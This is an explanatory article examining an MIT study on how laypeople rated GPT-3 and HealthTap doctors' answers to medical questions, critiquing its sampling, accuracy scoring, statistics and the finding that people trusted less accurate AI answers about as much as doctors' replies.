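# The MIT study on trust in medical advice from AI and from doctors

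## Where the study came from and what was known before it

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports an experiment on how ordinary people judge written answers to medical questions when some come from doctors and others from an artificial intelligence (AI) program. Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab ran it with Chethan Sarabu of Stanford Medicine and Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research. They wanted to know whether people could tell the two sources apart, how people rated each source's answers, and whether naming a source changed the ratings. Participants could not tell the sources apart. They rated the AI's more accurate answers more trustworthy than the doctors', and its less accurate ones about as trustworthy as the doctors'.

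### The journal and the dates

The journal *NEJM AI* received the manuscript in June 2023, accepted it in October 2024 and published it on 13 May 2025. The team had posted a preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in August 2024. A preprint is a version of a paper that authors release themselves, outside a journal. Most of the news coverage came in January 2026.

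The study passed peer review at *NEJM AI*, a monthly journal on AI in medicine that some of that coverage confused with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. NEJM Group, a division of the Massachusetts Medical Society, publishes both, but *NEJM AI* has its own editor-in-chief, Isaac Kohane. The *New England Journal of Medicine* dates back to 1812, according to NEJM Group. The publisher announced the launch of *NEJM AI* on 12 December 2023, about six months after the MIT manuscript came in. In that announcement, *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), Kohane promised to apply "the same rigorous standards as our flagship journal".

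### GPT-3, ChatGPT and later models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by predicting one word after another. This procedure does not check sentences against the facts, so a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such errors hallucinations.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. In its original form, it continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI then trained some versions further, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AIwire (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT that OpenAI had tuned for conversation from a newer series, GPT-3.5, so that it could take follow-up questions and reject inappropriate requests.

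The MIT team used text-davinci-002 at its default settings and called it GPT-3, which is a slightly loose label. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, puts it among the InstructGPT models, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* groups it under GPT-3.5. The model is older than ChatGPT and lacked ChatGPT's training for conversation. OpenAI switched it off on 4 January 2024, seven months before the preprint appeared and sixteen months before the journal article did.

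GPT-3's answers in the MIT study averaged a little over 40 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211 when another team gave it patients' questions in December 2022. In one question from the MIT study, a person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might help but nobody could guarantee it. The doctor had answered no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube.

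Chatbots of late 2026 are several generations newer than the model in the study. They commonly work through a problem in writing before answering, search the web, and keep track of a long exchange. Shekar and colleagues listed their model's age as a limitation, but argued that their findings would apply to newer models because these share the same basic design and still hallucinate. This seems reasonable for how people react to a wrong answer. But it doesn't show how often current chatbots give wrong answers, and it depends on people judging long, conversational replies much as they judge replies of two or three sentences.

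### Patients who did not want a machine

Before ChatGPT, some of the best-known research on patients and AI found that people were reluctant to use it for medical care. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran experiments on how people choose between human and automated care. People were less likely to use care from an automated provider, and they were willing to pay less for it. They also responded less to differences in how well providers performed, and they counted automation itself as a drawback. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Andrea Bonezzi's joint research on consumers' receptivity to medical AI* (2019), which excerpts the researchers' own summary, the reluctance extended from skin cancer screening to pacemaker surgery.

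Longoni's team traced this to the worry that a machine will treat the patient as an average case and miss whatever is particular to them, which they named uniqueness neglect. Several of the experiments support that reading. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual than others. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, and also when the patient was somebody else. In the last experiment, it also disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision rather than replacing it.

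Researchers disputed how general this resistance is, though their positions do not seem very far apart. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reexamined the same data and pointed out that participants preferred the human only when the two providers had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had only ever claimed resistance "all else equal". They argued that people treat automation as one drawback among other considerations, and that a good enough record can outweigh it.

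More important for the MIT study, these participants were choosing a provider and knew which one was a machine. Someone can dislike the idea of an AI doctor and still think well of a paragraph an AI wrote, especially if they aren't told where it came from.

### Professionals who preferred the chatbot

The second line of research had people read actual answers. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023, two months before the MIT manuscript reached its journal. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members post medical questions, volunteers reply, and moderators check the volunteers' credentials. Each question came from October 2022 and already had a reply from a verified physician. On 22 and 23 December 2022, the researchers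 typed the questions into ChatGPT, opening a new session for each one.

Three licensed health professionals then compared each pair of answers, for a total of 585 evaluations. They did not know the source of each answer, since people's opinion of a source can affect how they judge what it produced. The researchers shuffled the order, labelled the answers only "response 1" and "response 2", and removed giveaways such as a statement by the chatbot that it was an AI.

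The evaluators picked the better answer and then rated each one for quality and empathy on Likert scales, which offer a fixed set of ordered, numbered choices. The quality scale ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The MIT study also used Likert scales, with levels of agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the evaluators judged | ChatGPT | Physicians on the forum |
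|---|---|---|
| Average quality, 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average empathy, 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which questions were sampled, was 75.0% to 81.8%.

Ayers and colleagues reported that the differences in quality and empathy were statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant when one at least as large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were really no difference, which they write as p < 0.05. A significant difference can still be small. A result that is not significant doesn't show that two things are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. This caveat applies to the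 MIT study, where the difference between the doctors' answers and the less accurate AI answers was not significant.

There are several reasons to be careful about interpreting the large preference for ChatGPT. The physicians wrote 52 words on average, about a quarter of ChatGPT's length. When the researchers looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%. The evaluators were blinded, but they were also coauthors of the paper, and they rated accuracy only as part of quality, not separately. In one published example, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician simply listed the warning signs that should send the runner to an emergency room. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's longer reply, which scored far higher on empathy, even though they gave the physician's reply a higher average score for quality (4.67 against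 4.33).

The chatbot was also compared with volunteers typing short replies on Reddit, who are probably a weak stand-in for doctors at work. A later test with newer models, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, also suggests this. On nine of ten criteria, at least 45% of the ratings of physicians' Reddit replies were negative. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions that health professionals had asked about drug treatment. The physicians' answers were markedly better, and ChatGPT's were three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. The MIT study shares the weakness of the Reddit comparison to some degree, since its doctors' answers also came from an online forum, run by the telemedicine company HealthTap.

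### What the MIT team wanted to add

Shekar and colleagues took the Ayers study as their point of departure. Their complaint was that it "solely focused on the expert evaluator's viewpoint" and left out the public. Ayers and colleagues had themselves noted that they did not ask patients. As the MIT team saw it, nobody had put such answers in front of the laypeople who would be reading them, or looked at what laypeople make of the wrong ones. (Their wording is a little more careful: recent studies had "primarily" considered the physician's perspective.)

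The team argued that testing a model's accuracy with expert judges can miss a danger to people who use it without an expert at hand. If a model gives mostly poor medical answers, physicians who test it will notice and judge it unfit for the purpose, but a layperson may find the same answers clear and convincing, and act on them. To study that danger, the team needed laypeople as readers and AI answers of known accuracy, so they first had physicians rate GPT-3's answers.

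Because the team knew how accurate the advice was, it could also identify overtrust, which means trusting advice more than its accuracy warrants. The earlier studies could not have found overtrust, because Longoni's participants had no advice to assess and the Ayers evaluators did not sort the answers into right and wrong. The preprint does not cite Longoni's work, although one of its three research questions, on whether naming the source changes people's ratings, partly overlaps with it.

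Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) have since asked laypeople too. For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, they had 1,454 American adults each read one answer to one of 65 Ayers questions. These readers also trusted the chatbot's answers more than the physicians', whichever source they believed they were reading. The study did not separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it supports the MIT team's finding of a preference but does not test overtrust.

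How much these findings can show depends on the difference between stated trust and reliance. Stated trust is how trustworthy a person says an answer is. Reliance is what the person then does, such as take a tablet, cancel an appointment or go to the emergency room. The MIT study measured stated trust. It also asked participants how inclined they would be to follow the advice or seek medical care, but the question was somebody else's and they were only imagining themselves as the patient, and nobody observed what they did afterwards. Some of Longoni's experiments involved real choices, which come closer to reliance. Stated trust and reliance can differ in either direction. A person may rate an answer four out of five for trustworthiness and still ring their own doctor before doing anything, while another who claims to distrust chatbots may follow one's advice at night because the clinic is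 closed.

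## How laypeople rated the answers without knowing who wrote them

The MIT team ran three online experiments, each with a separate group of about 100 people. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The second rated the answers without being told the source, and the third rated them with a source label that could be false. The finding that people prefer the AI's better answers to the doctors' comes from the second experiment. The evidence for it is reasonably good for the particular answers the team used but much weaker for doctors in general, mainly because the doctors' answers were short forum posts.

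### The questions and answers

Shekar and colleagues took 150 anonymous questions from HealthTap's public forum, each with a physician's reply. The questions came in equal numbers from six areas of medicine: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnosis and tests, procedures and surgery, medication and treatment, and recovery and wellness. One parent asked when to worry about a three-month-old's cough, and an American football player asked how to tape their hands and fingers to prevent injury. The team argued that using questions from a telemedicine platform made the study more realistic than earlier work.

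GPT-3 then answered each question. The team kept the default settings because it wanted to assess the basic model. One setting, the temperature, controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. At the default of 0.7, the choice is partly random, so GPT-3 might have answered the same question differently on another try. The settings also capped each answer at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), several times the length of a typical answer in the study.

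Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The team used these ratings to choose 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, then added 30 of the doctors' answers, for a total of 90.

This selection gave the high-accuracy AI answers an advantage. They were drawn from the 84 of GPT-3's 150 answers that qualified, whereas the preprint describes no similar sorting of the doctors' answers, so this is not quite a comparison between AI and doctors. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole preference, though, because the low-accuracy AI answers scored no worse than the doctors' answers.

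The preprint also leaves unclear whether the three sets of 30 answers share any questions. If they don't, the high-accuracy AI answers may have been responses to easier questions, which are easier to answer both clearly and correctly. Shekar and colleagues point out that participants understood the questions about equally well in all three sets, and conclude that differences in the ratings must come from the answers. But a question can be easy to understand and hard to answer, so this addresses only part of the problem. The physicians had also scored the difficulty of each question, so the team had the data for a better check.

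### Guessing who wrote an answer

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. It asked for adults fluent in English, with a balance of men and women. After the team excluded people who did not finish or who failed the screening questions or an attention check, 98 remained in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 100 in the third. Each person saw ten of the 90 question-and-answer pairs, drawn at random, so about ten people in each experiment rated any given answer.

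In the first experiment, participants guessed whether each answer was written by a doctor or an "AI text generator". They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy AI answers, which is about what random guessing would produce.

Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference between these percentages (p = 0.65) and concluded that participants could not tell the sources apart. However, their test compared the three percentages with each other, not with the 50% expected from guessing. Better evidence for their conclusion is that all three percentages are close to 50%. With a little over 300 guesses for each kind of answer, chance could easily move a percentage by five or six points. Participants may have had a slight ability to tell the sources apart that the experiment was too small to detect, but it would have been of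 little practical use.

Participants did not seem to notice that they were guessing. Their average confidence ratings ranged from 3.77 to 4.02 on a scale of 1 to 5, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Shekar and colleagues link this to earlier research by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, who found that people rely on faulty rules of thumb to recognise AI writing.

The result applies to short, plain replies from a 2022 model, which were about as long as the doctors' own. A current chatbot's reply could be easier to recognise because it may run to several paragraphs with headings and lists. The finding is more relevant to settings where an AI drafts messages sent under a doctor's name than to everyday chatbot use, where people already know an AI is answering.

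### Higher ratings for the accurate AI answers

Participants in the second experiment were not told that an AI had written some of the answers, and they did not have to guess the source. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each answer, how trustworthy it was, and how "complete and satisfactory" it was. They also answered yes or no on whether it was a valid response.

| What participants judged | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | p-value |
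|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer, 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | below 0.0001 |
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 0.011 |
| Found it trustworthy, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 0.005 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 0.004 |

The high-accuracy AI answers did better on all four measures. Participants read and rated one answer at a time, whereas the health professionals in the study by Ayers and colleagues compared a doctor's answer with an AI's and chose the AI's. The preference here is therefore a difference between average ratings. Because participants didn't know who wrote each answer, their ratings reflect their opinion of the text, not of AI.

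The questionnaire also did not define "valid". Some participants may have taken it to mean medically correct, and others only that the reply addressed the question. The ratings for trustworthiness and completeness are easier to interpret.

The team also asked what people would do after receiving each answer. Participants were somewhat more inclined to follow the high-accuracy AI answers than the doctors' (4.00 against 3.68) and somewhat less inclined to look for more information (3.65 against 3.94). They were about equally inclined to seek medical attention (3.56 against 3.42). None of these measures differed significantly across the three kinds of answer (p-values of 0.094, 0.10 and 0.26), so the team found a difference in stated trust but did not establish one in what people said they would do. The first two differences are in the direction expected if people act on what they trust, and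 a larger study might have confirmed them.

### What the statistical model corrects for

The second experiment produced about 960 ratings on each measure, but the ratings are not independent. Each participant gave ten of them, and some people rate almost everything highly. About ten people rated each answer, and some answers are better than others, so two or three very bad answers from doctors could produce dozens of low ratings.

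To allow for this, the team used a linear mixed-effects model. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = average for that kind of answer + the person's tendency + the individual answer's tendency + remaining variation

A person's tendency is how far above or below other people they generally rate, and an answer's tendency is how far above or below others of its kind it generally scores. The model estimates how widely people and answers vary, so researchers can work out whether a difference between two kinds of answer is larger than they would expect from the chance selection of people and answers.

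The team's model gives a p-value of 0.005 for the difference in trust between the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers. A simple calculation that treated all the ratings as independent would give a value below one in a million, because it would ignore differences between people and between individual answers. Those differences accounted for about 40% of the variation in the trust ratings.

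The p-values in the table include a second correction, because the team compared three kinds of answer in pairs. That makes three comparisons on each measure, and each extra comparison increases the chance that a random difference will look significant. The team raised the p-values to account for this, using a standard method called the sequential Bonferroni correction, but did not adjust for the survey having eight questions. A stricter approach would also multiply each p-value by eight. The differences in understanding, trust and completeness would still be significant, with trust at 0.04, but the difference in validity would not (about 0.085).

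### How large the difference in trust is

The gap in trust was 0.41 points, about the same as raising two out of every five ratings by one point.

The average rating of the high-accuracy AI answers was about 0.4 standard deviations above that of the doctors' answers, a gap researchers usually regard as small to medium. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was 1.13 for the doctors' answers and 0.86 for the AI answers, or about 1.0 for the two together. If one rating were drawn at random from each kind of answer, the AI answer's rating would be higher about 61 times in 100, splitting ties evenly, compared with 50 times in 100 if there were no difference.

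The size of the difference is also quite uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.65 points, so the true difference for answers like these could be quite small or fairly large.

Both averages are close to 4, one step short of strong agreement that the answer is trustworthy, so participants generally trusted the doctors' answers too. They trusted the accurate AI answers somewhat more. The difference was about half the 0.87-point gap in quality that Ayers and colleagues found when health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers with those of physicians on Reddit. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges and measures.

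The largest gap in the MIT results was in understanding, where the high-accuracy AI answers scored 0.61 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) higher than the doctors' answers. People may have trusted the doctors' answers less partly because they found them harder to follow, but the team did not test this. The same pool of doctors' answers scored 4.32 for understanding in the first experiment and 3.97 in the second, while the score for the high-accuracy AI answers hardly changed (4.53 and 4.58). Both groups of 100 people understood the AI answers better, but the gap was much smaller in the first group, at 0.21 points.

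### One question in full

The person who asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema was 25, according to *Lung surgery*, a page of questions on HealthTap.

The question probably comes from confusing two conditions. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease, usually caused by smoking, in which damaged lungs hold too much air and leave the person short of breath. Some people with advanced emphysema have lung volume reduction surgery, in which surgeons cut away the most damaged parts of the lung. *Twenty four-month follow-up after bullectomy, unilateral and bilateral lung volume reduction surgery* (Bascarevic, Ercegovac and colleagues, 2024) describes operations that removed 20 to 30% of the lung's volume.

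Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, most often on the chest or neck. UF Health's *Subcutaneous Emphysema* describes a smooth bulge that crackles when pressed, and lists a collapsed lung, a broken facial bone and a tear in the airway among the possible causes. Doctors generally treat the source of the air leak. According to the medical reference work StatPearls, the trapped air then usually clears by itself, probably in less than ten days, but air under the skin can also be a sign of a life-threatening problem elsewhere.

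Removing part of a lung is therefore not a treatment for subcutaneous emphysema, and can cause it. In the study by Bascarevic and colleagues, ten of the 39 patients who had lung volume reduction surgery developed subcutaneous emphysema afterwards.

In a 66-word reply, the doctor answered no and pointed to a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The doctor added that the air under the skin can take days to go even after the lung has expanded again, and described lung volume reduction as an elective procedure, not a treatment for "an acute process". The reply simplifies the causes somewhat, but it corrects the misunderstanding and gives the reader a good idea of what treatment would involve.

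GPT-3's hedged 16-word reply leaves the person believing that a major operation might help, and it gives no hint that they might have a collapsed lung. It would have been a fair answer if they had asked about pulmonary emphysema.

A layperson could still rate GPT-3's answer well. It is a single grammatical sentence, it repeats the terms in the question, and it is as cautious as people expect a careful doctor to be. The doctor's reply includes "pneumothorax" and the abbreviation "Subcut.", and a reader needs to know the difference between elective and acute care to understand its last sentence. Someone who doesn't know that emphysema can mean two things has no obvious reason to doubt GPT-3's answer.

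The preprint reports ratings only as averages for each kind of answer, so readers can't tell how participants reacted to this pair, or whether they saw it. It also omits the physicians' accuracy score for the pair. The example illustrates how a clear answer can be poor, but it doesn't show how often this happened in the experiment.

### Forum posts as a stand-in for doctors

Other doctors' answers in the preprint are much less careful. The reply to the football player has several typing errors, including "gt" for "get" and an unclosed bracket. A person who had suffered a brain injury asked how to diagnose the cause of their constant headaches. The doctor copied the whole question into the reply before recommending a visit to a family doctor or a paediatric neurologist. Another doctor, asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, used most of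 the reply to correct the person's description of how pacemakers work.

GPT-3's answers to the same questions are fluent and well organised, but not always more useful than the doctors' answers. Its advice for the football player included taping the fingers together so that they could not move independently. The doctor covered that too, and also warned that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off circulation.

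Some of the oddness comes from HealthTap's format. Replies on the forum have a short headline, then a colon, then the text, and a doctor's sentence can run across the colon, as in "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways". In HealthTap's *Hat could be the cause of getting subcutaneous emphysema randomly again?* (2017), one headline breaks off in the middle of a word, as "Subcutaneous emphyse". A regular user of the site would be used to this, but it may well have looked careless to a Prolific participant who didn't know where the answers came from.

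HealthTap also limited the length of its doctors' replies. *Ask A Doctor*, an early InformationWeek report on the service, put the limit at 400 characters. The reply to the football player is longer than that, so the limit cannot have applied to every answer in the study. But in 2019 a doctor on the forum still told a user that space for a response was limited (HealthTap, 2019). Another doctor on the same page said that the people answering were volunteers and might skip a question that was hard to understand.

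HealthTap did not present these replies as medical advice. Its chief executive, Ron Gutman, told InformationWeek that the doctors were providing education and that a patient would have to visit a physician to find out more. Each question went to several doctors, who could mark whether they agreed with each other's answers. The emphysema question, for example, had received answers from two doctors. The MIT participants saw one reply without any of this context.

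The doctors may also have had information that participants lacked. The reply about headaches mentions a 17-year-old girl, but the question printed in the preprint gives neither age nor sex. HealthTap let users enter such details for doctors to consider. A recommendation to see a paediatric neurologist makes sense for a 17-year-old, but would seem strange to a participant picturing an adult.

Hedrih (2025) raised a similar concern in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. He wrote that doctors on such forums contribute voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. He suggested that the results might differ if doctors were clearly trying to do their best.

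Some evidence suggests that the choice of human answers for comparison matters this much. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the comparison on drug treatment, three evaluators with different levels of experience each preferred the physicians' answer to ChatGPT's in at least 97% of 70 cases. That study differs from the MIT one in other ways, including who judged the answers, but its result makes it hard to treat the MIT ratings as a general verdict on doctors' written advice.

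None of this means the participants' ratings were mistaken. A patient who can't follow an answer has good reason to rate it low, and people do look for medical information on sites like HealthTap. In the experiment, laypeople rated accurate answers from GPT-3 higher than typical replies on one free forum.

### Why the text analysis does not settle the matter

Shekar and colleagues checked whether differences in the writing could explain the results. They used software to compare the length, emotional tone and readability of the answers and found no significant differences.

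| Average for each kind of answer | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 0.154 |
| Sentiment, -1 to 1 | 0.03 | -0.13 | 0.05 | 0.107 |
| Reading ease, higher is easier | 24.6 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 0.250 |

One strength of the study is that the AI's and doctors' answers were similar in length. In many comparisons the AI writes far more than the doctor, which makes it hard to tell whether people like the content or just the quantity. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that evaluators often judged AI answers more complete, but that those answers also tended to be longer. The MIT participants found the high-accuracy AI answers more complete even though these were, if anything, slightly shorter than the doctors'.

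The team went further and argued that the analysis controlled for "any confounding factors" in the language of the questions and answers. That is too strong. The readability score is the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The readability formula counts a typing error such as "gt" as a short, easy word, and it ignores missing words, confusing order and any question that the doctor has pasted into the reply. By this measure, the high-accuracy AI answers were slightly harder to read than the doctors', but participants found them considerably easier to understand, so the formula did not measure whatever made the doctors' answers difficult.

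The sentiment score has a similar weakness. It comes from VADER, software made for social media that adds up the positive and negative associations of the words in a text, with adjustments for things like negation. Many of the negative words in a medical answer will be symptoms and diseases, so the score is a poor guide to whether the writer sounds kind or competent.

The analysis also seems to cover all 300 answers collected (150 from doctors and 150 from GPT-3), not just the 90 used in the experiments, so it does not rule out differences within that smaller set. Recalculating the p-value for sentiment from the published averages and standard deviations gives the published figure of 0.107 with all 300 answers, but about 0.45 with 30 answers of each kind.

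Researchers could test this more directly by having people rate the doctors' answers again after an editor corrected the spelling and removed the stray headlines. If the trust gap shrank, presentation would be part of the explanation. They could also check whether the gap remains among answers that participants understood equally well. The preprint includes a promise to release the raw data, which would make the second check possible without a new experiment.

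### Who took part and what they had to imagine

Of the 294 participants across the three experiments, 250 were between 18 and 49. Only eight were 65 or older, and just one of them was in the second experiment. Older people tend to have more health problems and more experience of doctors, so having so few of them is a significant gap in a study of medical advice. Nearly half of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

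Shekar and colleagues acknowledged these limits, replying that Prolific tries to recruit as broad and representative a sample as possible, but that their participants may have been unusually comfortable with technology. That may not matter much for the blinded ratings, since participants could not favour or penalise an AI they didn't know about. Age and education could matter more, because they affect how easily people follow a medical explanation and how much they already know.

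The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. The team said this approach still gives a broad understanding of public perception, but conceded that it removes people's existing knowledge of their condition and their emotional investment in the answer. Their absence could affect the results in either direction. A person with air under their skin after a chest injury might see at once that GPT-3 had missed the point, while a frightened person might be more willing to accept any answer that offered hope. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* notes that studies comparing the empathy of AI and clinicians have often relied on stand-ins for patients and have mostly used written text.

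Before each of the three questions about what they would do next, participants read the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." This invited them to picture the answer coming from their own doctor, though it did not reveal who wrote it. Their willingness to follow an AI answer may partly reflect trust in that imagined doctor, and it does not measure how willing they would be to follow a chatbot. The question about trustworthiness did not include the instruction, but participants answered the whole set of questions ten times and may still have had their doctor in mind.

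Finally, each participant saw one question and one reply, with no chance to ask anything further. Shekar and colleagues called this a crucial limitation, because doctors in practice are likely to ask for more information before giving advice. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians' first written replies were often a series of questions, while chatbots usually listed possible explanations straight away. A reply that asks for more information would probably score badly for completeness, even when asking is the right thing to do. HealthTap's public forum also discouraged such exchanges, because its posts were not linked and a doctor who needed to know more had to ask the person to start again with a new question.

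## Whether people trusted wrong and harmful answers

Participants also rated 30 of GPT-3's answers that physicians had marked down for accuracy, and trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. This finding is the basis for the claim that people trust AI medical advice even when it is wrong. The study supports a weaker claim, because physicians considered most of these answers debatable, not plainly wrong, and nobody assessed whether any of them could cause harm. A second group of physicians, who did not know which answers came from an AI, scored GPT-3's answers almost as high as the doctors'.

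### How the physicians scored accuracy

Shekar and colleagues recruited four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. For each of the 150, they had to say whether all the information in it was accurate:

- Yes (3 points): everything in the answer is accurate and up to date.
- Maybe (2 points): some of the information is debatable or depends heavily on the situation.
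- No (1 point): the answer includes inaccurate information.

The team added up the four ratings, which gave each answer a score from 4 to 12. Scores of 10 or more counted as high accuracy and scores of 9 or less as low accuracy.

| The four physicians' ratings | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | 12 | High |
| Yes, Yes, Maybe, Maybe | 10 | High |
| Yes, Maybe, Maybe, Maybe | 9 | Low |
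| Maybe, Maybe, Maybe, Maybe | 8 | Low |
| Yes, Yes, No, No | 8 | Low |
| No, No, No, No | 4 | Low |

An answer could therefore be in the low-accuracy group even if no physician found an error in it. The total also doesn't show whether the physicians disagreed. A score of 8 could mean that all four thought the answer debatable, or that two thought it entirely accurate and two found an error.

The preprint is inconsistent about answers with three Yes ratings and one No. These ratings add up to 10, which counts as high accuracy, but the main text says a high-accuracy answer cannot have any No ratings. If the team used the score, some high-accuracy answers may have contained an error that one physician noticed.

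Of the 150 answers, 84 (56%) had high accuracy, 53 (35.3%) medium and 13 (8.7%) poor. The team merged the medium and poor answers into a low-accuracy group, then picked 30 of those 66 for the experiments. In the preprint, the team does not say how many of the 30 were poor. At least 17 must have been medium, since only 13 poor answers existed, and a random pick would have given about six poor answers and 24 medium ones.

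This makes "even when it's wrong" a misleading summary. The website Digital Health Insights, for example, described the low-accuracy answers as "containing errors or inappropriate recommendations", which is presumably true of the poor answers and some medium ones. For many of the others, it is more accurate to say people trusted advice physicians had doubts about.

A rating of Maybe can also reflect the question more than the answer. The doctor and GPT-3 both replied to the question about medical marijuana that there was little or no research available. A careful physician might consider almost any answer to that question debatable.

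The team acknowledged that four physicians were fewer than ideal, but did not think it mattered much, because the scores only had to sort the answers into two categories. But sorting answers this way makes small disagreements matter more for answers near the cut-off. If one physician changes one rating from Yes to Maybe, an answer that scored 10 moves from high accuracy to low. The preprint also gives no statistic for how well the physicians agreed.

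### How participants rated the low-accuracy answers

In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers between the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers on all four measures of quality.

| What participants judged | Doctors | Low-accuracy AI | High-accuracy AI | p, low vs doctors | p, low vs high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
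| Understood the answer, 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 | below 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 87% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Found it trustworthy, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Participants found the low-accuracy AI answers much easier to understand than the doctors' answers. None of the other differences involving the low-accuracy answers was significant. Participants generally agreed that these answers were trustworthy, giving them an average trust rating of 4.06.

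The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer is a better test of whether people notice inaccuracy than the comparison with doctors, which has received most of the attention. The same model wrote both kinds in much the same style, so the forum's typing errors and odd headlines do not affect this comparison. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers slightly worse on every measure, including 0.20 points lower for trust, but chance could explain any one of these differences.

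The third experiment, which added source labels to the same answers, gives some reason to think that the difference in trust between high- and low-accuracy AI answers is real. Participants' trust ratings, as a simple average across the labels, were 4.25 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.01 for low-accuracy ones and 3.92 for doctors' answers. The gap between the two kinds of AI answer was 0.24 points, close to the 0.20 in the second experiment. But the team did not test this gap for significance, and participants in both experiments read the same 60 AI answers, so the similar results may partly reflect quirks of those answers.

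In the second experiment, 87% of ratings called the low-accuracy answers valid, so if participants did notice something wrong, it had little effect on their judgement. This is not surprising, because someone without medical training can notice that an answer is vague or misses the point but usually cannot check whether a treatment works.

It is harder to say whether this amounts to overtrust, because that depends on how much trust the answers deserved. There is no agreed way to convert a physicians' score of 8 out of 12 into a trust rating from 1 to 5. A sensible but debatable answer might deserve a 4, while one with a dangerous mistake clearly does not. Results for the poor answers alone would be more informative, but the team did not report them. Even those results might not have settled much, because with perhaps six poor answers and about ten people rating each, they would have included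 only about 60 ratings.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Participants trusted the low-accuracy AI answers 0.21 points more than the doctors' answers. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they trusted the two equally. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference, and the same data might fit a moderate difference just as well.

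The MIT preprint in places treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there was no difference. It describes participants as having "a relatively equal tendency" to follow all three kinds of answer because the differences were not significant. It makes the opposite mistake in a discussion heading, which treats a non-significant difference as established by saying that low-accuracy AI answers "are deemed more trustworthy" than doctors' answers. The text under the heading concedes that the difference was not significant. The preprint's abstract said that the low-accuracy answers performed very similarly to the doctors' "if not more". The journal's abstract, which the MIT Media Lab reproduces, is more careful and omits "if not more".

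A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows how large the difference could be. The preprint doesn't include one, but Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, describe how to estimate one from a published difference and its p-value. The method suits studies with at least 60 participants, according to Scientifically Sound's *How to calculate the confidence interval from a p value* (2016), and this experiment had 96.

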